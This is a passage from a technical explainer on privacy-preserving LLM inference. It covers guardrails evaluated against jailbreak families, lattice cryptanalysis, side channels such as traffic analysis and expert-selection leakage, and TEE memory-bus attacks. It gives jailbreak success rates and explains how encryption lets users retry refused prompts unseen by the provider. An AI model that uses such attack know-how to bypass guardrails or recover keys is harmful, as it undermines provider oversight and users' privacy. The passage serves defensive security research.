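| GradSafe | 62.3% | 10.8% | 3 of 1,805 | 110 GiB |

The percentages are averages over the six families. The second column of percentages is much lower than the first because the model can refuse an attack that gets past the guardrail. GradSafe stopped more than a third of the attacks but hardly reduced the number that succeeded, so it must mostly have stopped attacks the model would have refused anyway.

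Encryption had little to do with these weak results, since the encrypted guardrails made the same decision as the unencrypted versions in 99.7% of cases. Llama Guard did well against some attacks, cutting the success rate of one family, GCG, from 13% to 2%. But all three guardrails let through at least 98.5% of the attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages, and 16.2% of these attacks succeeded even with Llama Guard.

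The guardrails didn't make users wait longer, because each finished its check while the model was still generating its 200-token answer, but they needed a second graphics processor. The server can instead run Llama Guard and the main model side by side in the same ciphertexts, which takes no extra memory but cuts the number of requests it can handle at once from sixteen to eight.

HE-Guardrail restores only part of the oversight that a provider loses when prompts are encrypted. Only the user sees a refusal, so they can reword the request and try again as often as they like without the provider knowing. The provider therefore can't suspend the account or study new jailbreaks to improve the guardrail. Min and colleagues also assume that users follow the encryption protocol correctly, even if their prompts are malicious.

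Letting the provider see the value of g would solve some of these problems, but it would weaken every user's privacy. The provider chooses the guardrail, and the encryption doesn't limit it to safety checks. A provider that could see the result could also test whether a prompt mentions a particular patient or disease.

Unlike a public chat service, the hospital can read its own prompts, so it could screen them before encrypting them and keep records for later investigation. That would satisfy a provider that trusts the hospital, but not one that sells access to anyone who pays.

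## What the security proofs assume and leave out

The proof that a server learns nothing from an encrypted prompt assumes that ring-LWE, the problem of finding a secret polynomial from noisy equations, is too hard to solve. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers believe it because they have searched for a fast method for years without finding one. In 2026, some of them began using AI systems in the search.

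### Choosing the parameters

To set up CKKS, a designer chooses the degree N of the polynomials, the modulus and the size of the noise. The designer estimates how many operations the best known attack would need and adjusts these parameters until the attack is infeasible. A common target is 2¹²⁸ operations. If someone finds a better attack, the same parameters give less protection.

A larger N makes the secret harder to find, but a larger modulus makes it easier because the noise becomes smaller relative to the modulus. In the toy scheme, a noise of 2 is about 2% of the modulus, 97. With a modulus of 97,000, it would be about 0.002%, so the equations would be almost exact.

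Ordinary encryption, such as the US standard ML-KEM for setting up secure connections, can use small numbers because nobody needs to compute on the ciphertexts. CKKS needs room for a long chain of multiplications, so Themis needs a modulus more than 650 digits long and a much larger N.

| | ML-KEM | CKKS for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of the polynomials | 256 | typically 65,536 |
| Polynomials in the secret key | 2 to 4 | 1 |
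| Modulus | 3,329 | hundreds of digits |

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the problems this kind of encryption relies on. According to *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026), unreleased Claude models produced the research. Anthropic sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publishing.

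The algorithm works on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Finding an LWE secret amounts to finding the grid point nearest to a given point, which gets very hard as the number of dimensions grows. ML-KEM and ring-LWE use module lattices, whose points are short lists of polynomials that follow the rule xᴺ = −1. These polynomials form a cyclotomic ring, and the rank of the lattice is roughly the number of polynomials in each list.

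In these lattices, multiplying any grid point by x gives another grid point, a symmetry that ordinary lattices lack. The most practical attacks make essentially no use of this symmetry, as Ryan (2026) of the security company Trail of Bits explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. The new algorithm uses it when N is a power of two, as it is in both columns of the table.

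The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, reviewed the work in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Leaving out minor factors, it gives the running time as

N^(p(k) · log N),

where k is the rank and p is a polynomial. For a fixed rank this is quasi-polynomial in N, which means that it grows far more slowly than an exponential. For comparison, N^(log₂ N) and 2ᴺ are both 65,536 when N is 16. When N is 64, the first is about 69 billion and the second about 18 billion billion. A higher rank is much more costly for the attacker, because p(k) is in the exponent.

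The algorithm is currently no use against the US standards. CIRG calculates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the related standard for digital signatures. Older attacks need vastly less computation, and even they are far beyond practical reach. The algorithm also gains its advantage as the degree grows, but the standards keep the degree at 256 and raise the rank to increase security. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but doesn't know whether they will make real systems any easier to break.

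Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. It also found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the extra symmetry, and CIRG thinks Anthropic's other results strengthen the case for them. The finding about ordinary computers covers only Anthropic's papers, and CIRG also mentions recent work by others on attacks that break structured lattices on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. Those attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

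Before the paper was out, the quantum computing theorist Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that ring-LWE could no longer count as hard for quantum computers, and recalled asking years earlier why anyone would "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting larger keys and a less structured problem. Tsai (2026), in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, quotes a more cautious update, which notes that the running time is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on real encryption may depend strongly on whether someone can improve the dependence on rank.

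### What the results mean for encrypted models

Language-model systems based on CKKS typically use rings of the kind the algorithm attacks. Ryan reassures users of the standards that their degrees, at most 1,024, are much smaller than the attack requires. This reassurance doesn't automatically extend to FHE, because the CKKS systems have 256 times the degree of ML-KEM and a lower rank, with only one polynomial in each key.

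CKKS isn't broken, though. The attack needs a large quantum computer, and Ryan notes that the modulus, the size of the noise and the rank all have an outsized effect on whether it succeeds. CKKS differs from the standards in all of these, so it wouldn't be safe to assume that attacking it would take either a lot of computation or a little.

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the computing resources the algorithm would need against typical FHE parameters. CIRG's assessment covers the standards and doesn't mention FHE. The closest thing to a comment from the field comes from Goldwasser, who helped define semantic security in 1982 and co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, writes that an attack on deployed systems would take resources "of astronomical proportions"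 and recommends parameters large enough to withstand further advances made with AI.

An earlier scare also suggests that FHE can be more exposed than ordinary lattice encryption. In April 2024, Chen announced a fast quantum algorithm for LWE with certain parameters, a claim since withdrawn. Smart wrote in *Implications of the Proposed Quantum Attack on LWE* that the algorithm seemed to apply to BGV, an FHE scheme related to CKKS, but would have needed much improvement to apply to TFHE, a scheme that mostly works on single bits. According to *The Paper*, a discussion on the forum of the FHE library OpenFHE, this was because BGV and CKKS use a larger modulus relative to the number of dimensions.

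If structured lattices turn out to be weak, ordinary encryption can switch to unstructured ones, with larger keys. The penalty for FHE would be far greater. Suppose the hospital encrypted 65,536 numbers one at a time, as in the toy scheme, with a key of 65,536 entries. The ciphertexts would contain about 4.3 billion numbers, compared with 131,072 under ring-LWE. The hospital would also lose the slots that let a server process thousands of numbers at once.

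The hospital has to change its parameters before an attack becomes practical. An operator can store today's ciphertexts and decrypt them once an attack is found, and new parameters protect only new prompts. Patients' notes may still be sensitive in thirty years. The developer has less reason to worry, because today's weights will probably be worth little by then.

Secret sharing avoids much of this problem, because a server that keeps its shares gains nothing from a later breakthrough unless it also gets the other servers' shares. But many MPC systems use homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer for some steps, and those steps still depend on hard problems. The encrypted connections that carry the shares depend on them too, so an operator who records the traffic could decrypt it after a breakthrough.

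### When decrypted results get out

The adversary in the guessing game that defines secure encryption never sees a decrypted result. In 2021, Li and Micciancio showed that an adversary who does see decrypted CKKS results can use the small errors in them to recover the secret key.

The toy scheme shows why sharing CKKS decryptions can expose the key. Its two ciphertexts decrypt to 26 and 49, which the hospital rounds to 24 and 48, or messages 1 and 2. CKKS doesn't round the noise away. If the hospital shared 26 and 49 unrounded, the server could subtract them from the b values, 59 and 26, to get 33 and 74 modulo 97. These are the exact values of 3a₁ + 5a₂ for the two ciphertexts, so the server would have two equations it could solve for the key, (3, 5). Sharing only the rounded messages would hide the noise and keep the key safe.

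Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter game, IND-CPAD, which Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) describe in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*. The adversary still has to guess which of two messages the referee encrypted. It can also ask for computations on the ciphertext, and it can have a result decrypted if both messages would give the same result. If the messages are 2 and −2, for example, it can ask for the square, which is 4 in either case. An exact scheme that never makes mistakes returns 4, which the adversary already knew. CKKS might return 4.0003, and the extra 0.0003 depends on the noise and the key.

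The standard defence is noise flooding. Before releasing a result, the key holder adds fresh random noise that is much larger than the error already in it. The result then looks almost the same as the exact answer plus random noise, whatever the key is. Lee and colleagues prove that this adds at most

√(qn) / (2γ)

to the adversary's chance of winning, where q is the number of results released, n is the number of coefficients in each, and γ is the width of the new noise as a multiple of the largest possible error.

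For 1,024 results of 65,536 coefficients each, keeping the added chance below about one in a million requires a γ of 2³², or about 4 billion. The noise hides about ten decimal digits, so the computation must keep about ten more digits of precision than the hospital needs. A simpler proof adds up the risk from each result separately. Its bound grows with the number of results, q, instead of √q, so the noise would have to be 32 times as wide.

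Lee and colleagues used proof-checking software to verify this argument, because small gaps in such proofs are easy to miss on paper and can change the parameters. Their theorem assumes the error never exceeds its stated limit. It doesn't certify any particular CKKS software or parameters.

A hospital that doesn't share its decrypted answers doesn't need noise flooding. But it has to be careful about what it shares, since a log file sent to the provider's support desk could contain raw decrypted scores. Sending only the chosen words is much safer than sending the scores used to choose them.

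Designs in which the developer helps decrypt face the problem even if nobody publishes an answer. Each partial decryption depends on the developer's key, so it needs its own noise. If the developer helps once per token, a thousand answers of 100 tokens each require 100,000 partial decryptions. Lee and colleagues see such protocols as a possible next use for their method but haven't yet checked a proof for them.

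Nearly every major library for approximate arithmetic on encrypted data includes CKKS. Someone assessing a design should therefore find out whether the software adds noise to released results, and how many releases the designers assumed when they chose the noise's width.

### When the server doesn't follow the protocol

FHE lets a server run any computation on a ciphertext, including one the user didn't ask for. Belfort acknowledges that its server could run a different model and return the result as a valid encryption, and adds that conventional cloud AI services don't offer proof of correct computation either. That is true, but encryption gives the operator a stronger incentive to cheat, because a smaller model saves far more money when every token takes eight graphics processors half a second.

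A dishonest server can threaten secrecy as well. If it alters a ciphertext slightly, the answer may decrypt normally or come out as nonsense, depending on the noise and the key. The server can't see the result, but it may be able to infer it from what the hospital does next, such as resending the prompt. Each reaction can reveal a little about the key. Cryptographers call this a reaction attack, and *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (2026) presents one for CKKS that needs close to the smallest possible number of queries.

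Semantic security gives no protection here, because its security game doesn't include a client that reacts to the answers it decrypts. The hospital can reduce the risk by making its software behave the same way whether an answer is good or garbled, but it is harder to control how its staff react to a garbled one.

#### Proving that the right model ran

In verifiable FHE, the server sends the encrypted answer with a proof that it did the agreed computation. The hospital checks the proof before decrypting the answer. If the server has altered the ciphertext, the hospital's rejection doesn't depend on the secret key, so the server learns nothing from it.

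The proof has to refer to a particular model without revealing it. To allow this, the developer can publish a commitment to the weights, which keeps them hidden but prevents the developer from changing them later. The server then proves that it used the committed weights. This shows that the same model answered every time, but not that the model is any good. For that, someone has to test the model and confirm that its weights match the commitment.

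A proof is only useful if checking it takes less work than repeating the computation. Suppose a server multiplies 1 + 2x by 3 + 4x under the rule x² = −1 and reports −5 + 10x. It also reports the number 8, because

(1 + 2x)(3 + 4x) = (−5 + 10x) + 8(x² + 1).

The checker picks a random value for x, such as 7. The left side is 15 × 31 = 465, and the right side is 65 + 400 = 465. If the server had reported −5 + 11x, the right side would have been 472. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at at most two points, so a false answer will usually fail. The server has to commit to its answer before it knows x, or it could choose a false answer that passes at that point.

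The same check works for the much larger polynomials in CKKS. With N = 65,536 and a 59-bit prime modulus, an incorrect product has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing. *Northstar* (2026) develops proofs for this kind of polynomial arithmetic and includes verifiable FHE among its applications.

Some steps of CKKS are harder to prove than multiplication. Rescaling involves rounding, which isn't an equation between polynomials, so the server also has to prove that every remainder is small. The proof must also cover a lot of data. A fresh ciphertext in Themis contains about five million numbers, and a proof for one token would have to include the bootstraps in all 32 layers. Producing it adds a lot of work to a computation that is already slow.

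A proof of inference covers an ordinary run of the model, which is a far smaller computation to prove than a run under FHE. The proof can show a customer which model ran without revealing the weights to them. But whoever produces the proof normally needs to see the prompt and the activations, so it doesn't hide the prompt from an operator that both runs the model and produces the proof.

Testing the server takes less computation than having it prove that its results are correct. In Sperling and Kulkarni's design, the developer hides test inputs among the real data. A hospital could also send whole prompts whose correct answers it already knows, because the encryption keeps the server from recognising them by their content. If the server cheated on 5% of requests, 100 such tests would have a more than 99% chance of catching it at least once. But a server that cheated only once would probably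 not be caught.

For MPC, Mosformer's results suggest that protection against dishonest servers need not be prohibitively slow.

### Flaws above the hard problem

Even if ring-LWE is hard, a scheme built on it can fail because of a mistake in its design. In *AI grinding*, the privacy researcher Olejnik describes using AI to examine a newly published FHE scheme in August 2026 and finding such a mistake the same day.

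The scheme used the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets a program store a large number as its remainders after division by several smaller ones. For a family of noise distributions that the scheme allowed, the noise disappeared in this encoding. For example, a number from 0 to 14 can be stored as its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If the noise is always 0, 5 or 10, it never changes the remainder after division by 5, so anyone looking at that remainder sees its exact value.

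Once the noise was gone, an attacker could usually calculate the secret key directly from the public key. The paper also claimed that breaking the scheme would be as hard as solving ring-LWE, but its argument changed the noise distribution and so didn't prove this. Ring-LWE itself was unaffected. The systems that run language models use CKKS, not this scheme.

Olejnik and the mathematician Naskrecki found similar failures in other lattice-based designs. One voting protocol was supposed to let voters make fake receipts so that nobody could force them to prove how they had voted. For every permitted choice of parameters, the fakes had a statistical pattern that distinguished them from real receipts. In a commitment scheme, the checking rule allowed a multiplier of zero, which reduced the equation to 0 = 0 and let the same commitment open to any message. A scheme with this flaw could not bind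 anyone to a model's weights in advance.

Olejnik calls the method AI grinding. The AI proposes many possible attacks. The researchers trust none until they have tested it, and most fail. This works well for mistakes like these because a recovered key or a false opening is easy to check. The method also makes the search easy enough for people without a doctorate in cryptography to take part.

Other AI-assisted searches have looked at the underlying mathematics and at standard ciphers. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) is a set of tasks that measure how well language models can break cryptography. Schneier (2026) reports in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* that Anthropic used it to test its Mythos Preview model and found new weaknesses in HAWK and reduced-round AES. HAWK is a signature scheme (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results*). Reduced-round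 AES is a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, so the attack on it doesn't break full AES.

*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) addresses a quantum problem closely related to plain LWE, the unstructured problem that designers would fall back on. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found most of the algorithm in July 2026. Suitable forms of the quantum problem are equivalent to LWE, so a fast enough algorithm for them would break LWE. But this algorithm needs a quasi-polynomial number of specially prepared quantum states, and the known conversion from LWE supplies only a polynomial number. An attack on LWE would need either an algorithm that uses fewer states or a conversion that produces more.

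These cases are a reason to look first at what an encrypted-model system changes in the encryption itself. A new way of generating keys, encoding messages or adding noise can reveal the prompt to the server, so a system that introduces one needs its own security proof, and other cryptographers need time to look for mistakes in it. A new slot layout or a new polynomial for softmax can make answers less accurate, but it can't reveal the prompt, because the server could have done the same operations on the ciphertexts anyway.

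## What the operator can still observe

The security proofs for FHE and MPC cover what ciphertexts and shares contain. An operator can also see when a machine is running, how long each computation takes, which parts of memory it uses and how much data it sends. How much this reveals depends mainly on whether the program's steps change with the prompt.

### Fixed steps and data-dependent steps

An FHE or MPC circuit does the same operations in the same order for every prompt of a given length, whereas the branches an ordinary program takes, the addresses it reads and when it stops can all depend on its data. Where an ordinary program would choose between two results, the circuit always computes both and combines them using a hidden 1 or 0, much as HE-Guardrail does with an answer and a refusal.

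Small variations in speed reveal little to the operator under FHE. If a processor took slightly longer to multiply some ciphertexts than others, the delay would depend only on the ciphertexts, which the operator already has. In an ordinary program, the same kind of delay depends on the unencrypted values and can reveal something about them.

### Looking up a word

When an ordinary program looks up a token's vector, the address of the row reveals the token. The program can avoid this by reading every row and keeping only the one it needs. Llama-3-8B's table has 128,256 rows and takes up about 1 gigabyte. The chip already reads most of the model's 16 gigabytes of weights for each new token, so scanning the whole table adds less than a tenth to the amount of data read.

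Themis avoids the problem by having the hospital do the lookup, so the hospital needs a copy of the table. In Llama-3-8B, the table contains about 525 million of the 8 billion weights, which a developer who keeps the model secret may not want to share.

If the table stays on the server, the server has to compute over the whole table to look up a row, because it can't use an encrypted number as an address. An earlier method compares the encrypted token number with every row number, producing a list with a 1 in the right position and 0 everywhere else. *Private Embedding Lookup with Encrypted Compact Queries under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* avoids these comparisons. Suppose a table has two rows, containing 5 and 9. The hospital encrypts x = 1 to ask for the top row or x = −1 to ask for the bottom one, and the server computes 7 − 2x, which gives 5 or 9. For longer tables, x is one of many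 points on a circle in the complex plane, and the server combines successive powers of x in a similar way.

The paper's test used GPT-2's 50,257-row table, compressed into four tables of 1,024 rows each. The lookup took 24 milliseconds per token on one processor thread, compared with 445 for the earlier method. These are averages over a batch of 65,536 tokens, which would take about 26 minutes at the faster rate, so a hospital with a single 128-token prompt couldn't expect the same speed. Compression also makes the vectors less accurate. With a different table compressed to the same size, the accuracy of a film-review classifier fell from 88.6% to 84.5%.

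### Choosing an expert

Many large models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. An operator that can see which experts are active learns a great deal about the text. This does not affect the 8-billion-parameter model in the hospital example, which has only one feed-forward network per layer.

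Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, measured how much of a text can be recovered from the experts a model picks. They ran 100 million tokens of web text through gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that has 24 layers and picks 4 of 32 experts in each. They then trained a second model to reconstruct the text from those choices. On new 32-token passages, it recovered 91.2% of the tokens exactly. A simpler decoder that treated each token separately recovered 63.1%.

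Counting the possibilities makes this less surprising. There are 35,960 ways to pick 4 experts out of 32, so one layer's choice can carry up to about 15 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits. The information from different layers overlaps a lot, but there are 24 layers.

Nuriyev and Kulp assume that the observer knows the choices in every layer, as an operator running the model normally on its own machines would. An outsider would have to infer them from something like power use or the activity of each graphics processor, and would make mistakes. Random errors in the recorded choices made the reconstruction less accurate but didn't prevent it. Nobody has yet shown how well the method works on texts of hundreds or thousands of tokens.

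The simplest way to hide which experts a token uses is to run every expert on every token and keep only the selected experts' results. For gpt-oss-20b, this would mean eight times as much feed-forward work, which removes the savings from running only a few experts per token.

*SecMoE* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method for hybrids of FHE and MPC, in which the server combines the experts' weights before using them. For example, if two experts have the weights 3 and 8, and the encrypted choice is (0, 1), the server computes 0 × 3 + 1 × 8 and gets an encrypted 8. It still has to process every expert's weights, but it runs only one expert. The drawback is that the chosen weights are now encrypted, so the server has to multiply ciphertexts by ciphertexts. With this method, a model 63 times as large took 15.2 times as long to run. The design picks one expert per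 token and assumes that both sides follow the protocol.

### What a fixed circuit still reveals

Running the same steps for every prompt hides the prompt's content, but not the fact that someone sent it. Belfort says its server sees each request's time, network address and size. If each department of a hospital had its own address, the operator could count the cancer ward's requests and see when they came.

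The hospital can hide how long a prompt is by padding every prompt to the maximum length.

Answer length is harder to hide without wasting time, because the hospital has to fix the number of tokens in advance. If it always requests 100 tokens, the operator learns nothing from the length, but a 20-token answer wastes 47 seconds at Bel-0's speed of 1.7 tokens per second. The hospital could instead decrypt each token as it arrives and tell the server to stop at the end of the answer, which would save time but reveal the answer's length to the operator.

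The operator also knows the model's architecture, because it runs the circuit. It can count the layers and see the width of every matrix, even if all the weights are encrypted or secret-shared. This reveals nothing secret if the model has the same design as an open one. A developer with a new design could disguise it only by adding dummy layers or widening the matrices, and the extra computation takes as long to run as real computation.

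### Packet sizes and timing

Most language-model services send each piece of the answer as soon as the model produces it. Ordinary network encryption hides the words but adds a fixed number of bytes to each message, so the size of a packet shows the length of its text. "Malignant", for instance, is three letters longer than "benign". The operator and anyone on the route between the hospital and the cloud can record these sizes and the gaps between packets.

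In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether such records reveal the topic of a conversation. They sent 28 commercial models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions from the encrypted traffic and tested them on wordings the classifiers hadn't seen. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The score is high when a classifier finds most of the target conversations with few false alarms, and blind guessing would score about 50%.

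Target conversations would be much rarer for a real eavesdropper than in the test data. McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to one target conversation among 10,000 others. For the same number of models, 17, they expect an eavesdropper to find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms. This projection is much less certain than the scores, because the test data contained far fewer than 10,000 ordinary conversations for each target.

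Techniques for speeding up a model can leak more. In speculative decoding, a fast method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them all at once. The server sends correctly guessed tokens together, so packet sizes show which parts of an answer were easy to guess. Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, recorded this pattern for 50 medical questions, then tried to recognise the same questions in new traffic. Depending on the guessing method, they were right 77.6% to 100% of the time when the model's answers varied little, and 24% to 99.6% of the time when the answers varied more. Chance would give 2%. When they knew only similar questions, or common diseases, accuracy fell to between 20% and 40%.

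In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and identified the model from the traffic alone with 97.7% accuracy. They could tell apart two models built on the same base, because further training had changed how one of them answered. Using only the answers' traffic, they could also tell which of six kinds of request a user had made, such as writing code or summarising a text, with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% by chance.

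In a study of groups of AI agents working together on a task, traffic from just one agent was enough to identify which of ten types of task the group was doing, with 66.5% to 78% accuracy.

Pouryousef and colleagues hosted fairly small models on their own server and assumed that the eavesdropper knows where each exchange starts and ends and chooses from a known list of models or tasks. Traffic on the open internet would be messier. But doubling the list to 20 models reduced the accuracy only to 92%.

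#### Defences

| Defence | Tested by | Effect on the attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random padding | McDonald and Bar Or | score falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | extra text in every message |
| Five tokens per message | McDonald and Bar Or | score falls from 98.2% to 94.8% | text arrives in bursts |
| Dummy packets | McDonald and Bar Or | score falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | two to three times the traffic |
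| Random padding | Wei and colleagues | accuracy falls by 70% | messages up to 8.7 times as large |
| Padding to a fixed size | Wei and colleagues | accuracy falls by 98% | messages 230 times as large |

The first three rows are for GPT-4o mini, which was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models tested, sending five tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft introduced defences between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or warned them. Other providers declined or didn't reply. The scores above predate these fixes, so they don't show how exposed those services are now. But padding has not solved the problem. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports recovering an average of about 70% of the information in each conversation from medical and legal applications built on models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, despite the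 defences in use.

FHE removes most of this leak as a side effect. CKKS ciphertexts with the same parameters and level are all the same size, and the server does the same work for every token. The packets for "benign" and "malignant" therefore look alike, and the eavesdropper learns only the number of tokens. An ordinary service could achieve much the same by sending packets of a fixed size at a fixed rate, but this would use more data and make users wait longer.

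### Oblivious RAM

A program can sometimes keep the addresses it looks up secret without scanning the whole table. *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (Goldreich and Ostrovsky, 1996) shows how a small trusted processor can use a large memory that an adversary is watching. The processor encrypts the contents and repeatedly moves them, so the addresses it reads don't reveal which items the program needed.

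In their simplest version, the processor takes a table of four rows, adds two dummy rows, encrypts all six and puts them in a random order that only it knows. It also sets aside a buffer with room for two rows. To fetch a row, it first reads the whole buffer. It then reads the row from its place in the shuffled table or, if the row was already in the buffer, reads an unused dummy instead. Either way, it then rewrites the buffer with fresh encryption.

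Suppose the program needs row 3 twice. The first time, the processor finds row 3 at position 5 and copies it into the buffer. The second time, it finds row 3 in the buffer and reads a dummy at position 2. The operator sees reads at positions 5 and 2. If the program had asked for row 3 and then row 1, the operator would also have seen reads at two different, random positions. After two reads, the processor reshuffles everything without revealing the new order.

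With n rows, this version needs a buffer of about √n rows, and the processor has to read the whole buffer for every row it fetches. Goldreich and Ostrovsky's better version uses a series of buffers, each twice the size of the one before, and the extra work per read grows only as a power of log n.

They also proved that the extra work must grow at least as fast as log n. Suppose a program makes t reads from n rows. There are nᵗ possible sequences of reads, and the same pattern of visible addresses has to fit all of them, or the operator could rule some out. At each visible access, the processor has only a few hidden options, such as which of the rows it is holding to put back. If there are c options, then m accesses can serve at most cᵐ different sequences. So cᵐ must be at least nᵗ, which means that

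m ≥ t · log n / log c.

For example, with 1,024 rows and four options, each read takes at least five visible accesses. This argument assumes that the processor moves each row as a whole. *Yes, There is an Oblivious RAM Lower Bound!* (Larsen and Nielsen, 2018) removes that assumption for memories that must answer each request before receiving the next. Later designs match the bound to within a constant factor.

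Oblivious RAM hides which rows a program reads, but not how many it reads or when. If a program makes more reads for a longer prompt, the count still reveals the length. The operator also sees the total size of the memory.

Oblivious RAM also needs a trusted component that knows which row to fetch, so an FHE server can't use it on its own. It could be useful inside trusted hardware, but only to hide token table lookups and the choice of experts. An ordinary model uses its other weights in the same order for every prompt, so their addresses reveal nothing about the prompt. Even for the token table, a plain scan may be faster, because memory chips deliver consecutive data much faster than scattered rows.

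### Trusted execution environments

Commercial services that promise to keep prompts from their operators mostly use trusted execution environments (TEEs). A TEE encrypts its part of memory, and the processor stops other software, including the operating system, from reading it. Unlike an encrypted processor, whose registers hold only encrypted values, a TEE computes on unencrypted values at nearly full speed. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites a slowdown of 4–8% on NVIDIA's H100 under specific workloads.

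The customer has to be sure it is talking to a real TEE running the right program, so the chip signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the hardware and the program. The signing key traces back to the manufacturer. The hospital's software checks the attestation before sending any data, and the developer can do the same before releasing the weights.

Cohere's encrypted service, which opened in September 2026, works this way. Kerner reports that it combines a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor with NVIDIA graphics processors in their confidential mode, at no extra charge. Cohere says every answer comes with an attestation, and that Intel holds reference values for checking that the machine started with the approved software. Cohere also plans to publish the software so that outsiders can look for code that logs or leaks data. Attestation alone can't rule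 out such code, because it shows which program is running but not whether the program is safe. Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp also rely on hardware protection and attestation.

A TEE runs an ordinary program, so the points above about data-dependent steps apply to it. The operator's software still allocates memory to the TEE in blocks, called pages, and can sometimes find out which page the program is using. Each row of Llama-3-8B's token table fills two pages of the usual 4-kilobyte size, so knowing the page can be enough to identify the token. Intel (2026), in a technical paper on its memory protection, warns that timing the processor's cache can narrow the location further, to 64 bytes. The usual remedy is to write the program so that the memory addresses it uses don't depend on secrets, for example by reading the whole table for each lookup.

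Little is known yet about how much a language model leaks this way inside a TEE. According to *When Agents Handle Secrets*, nobody has systematically studied leaks through attention, the KV cache or speculative decoding in TEEs.

### When equal values look equal

Memory encryption in current server processors lacks the fresh randomness that semantic security requires. Intel explains that, with a given key, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext.

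Suppose a program stores a test result at a fixed address and overwrites it for each patient. Someone who can watch the encrypted memory might see the ciphertexts A, B, A, A. They can tell that the first, third and fourth patients had the same result and the second had a different one. If they also know that the first patient tested negative, they know all four results. Over time, they can build a dictionary that maps each ciphertext at that address to its value.

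The same value encrypts differently at different addresses, so the operator needs a separate dictionary of ciphertexts and their values for each address. The encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold eight weights of a typical model. Eight weights have far too many possible combinations to list, so weights are poor targets. Flags, counters and other values with few possibilities are much easier to identify. Even without a dictionary, if the software stored the attention keys and values for two identical prompts at the same addresses, the ciphertexts could match and show that someone had asked the same question twice.

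Manufacturers chose this kind of encryption to save space, since fresh randomness for every write has to be stored. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers used fresh randomness but could protect only a small amount of memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel changed the design to raise the limit from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. Language models need the larger amount. Software can add its own randomness to what it writes, but Intel notes that adding it once only makes the dictionary bigger. The randomness has to change with every write, which takes extra storage.

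Intel says its processors keep other software from reading the ciphertexts of its newer TEEs, so repeated ciphertexts are mainly a risk when someone has physical access to the machine. Against an attacker with that access, Intel claims only partial confidentiality and no protection against replay, in which the attacker puts old data back into memory.

### Attacks on the memory bus

In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that such physical attacks are practical. They put a device between a server's memory and its processor and recorded or altered the encrypted data passing through it. The WireTap and Battering RAM attacks worked on Intel servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. TEE.fail extended WireTap to DDR5, the type in current servers.

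Chuang and colleagues built their equipment for less than $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. By matching repeated ciphertexts, they recovered the secret key that an Intel processor uses to authenticate its attestations, on a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They also recovered signing keys from a protected virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors, which have a feature meant to hide ciphertexts from other software.

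Recovering an attestation key does more damage than reading a few values from memory. With the key, an operator can forge attestations for a program that runs outside any TEE. The hospital's software would accept the forgery and send its prompts, and a developer would release its weights. Chuang and colleagues also passed off another computer's NVIDIA attestation as their own, which let them run work on unprotected graphics processors while appearing to use protected ones.

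The manufacturers don't plan to fix this in existing processors. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says that its TEE isn't designed to stop physical attacks and that AMD won't provide a mitigation. Intel also says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks are out of scope. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that an update can't change how current processors encrypt memory.

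Some services now check where a machine is as well as what it is running. They accept only processors that a trusted cloud company has confirmed are in its data centres, or only individual chips on an approved list. This helps if the hospital trusts the cloud company to guard its buildings but doesn't trust all of its administrators and software. It doesn't help if the cloud company itself is the adversary, because it controls the buildings. It also doesn't help a developer that installs its model at the hospital and wants to hide the weights from the hospital, because the hospital can open the machine.

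## Compiling a program so that its runtime data are random

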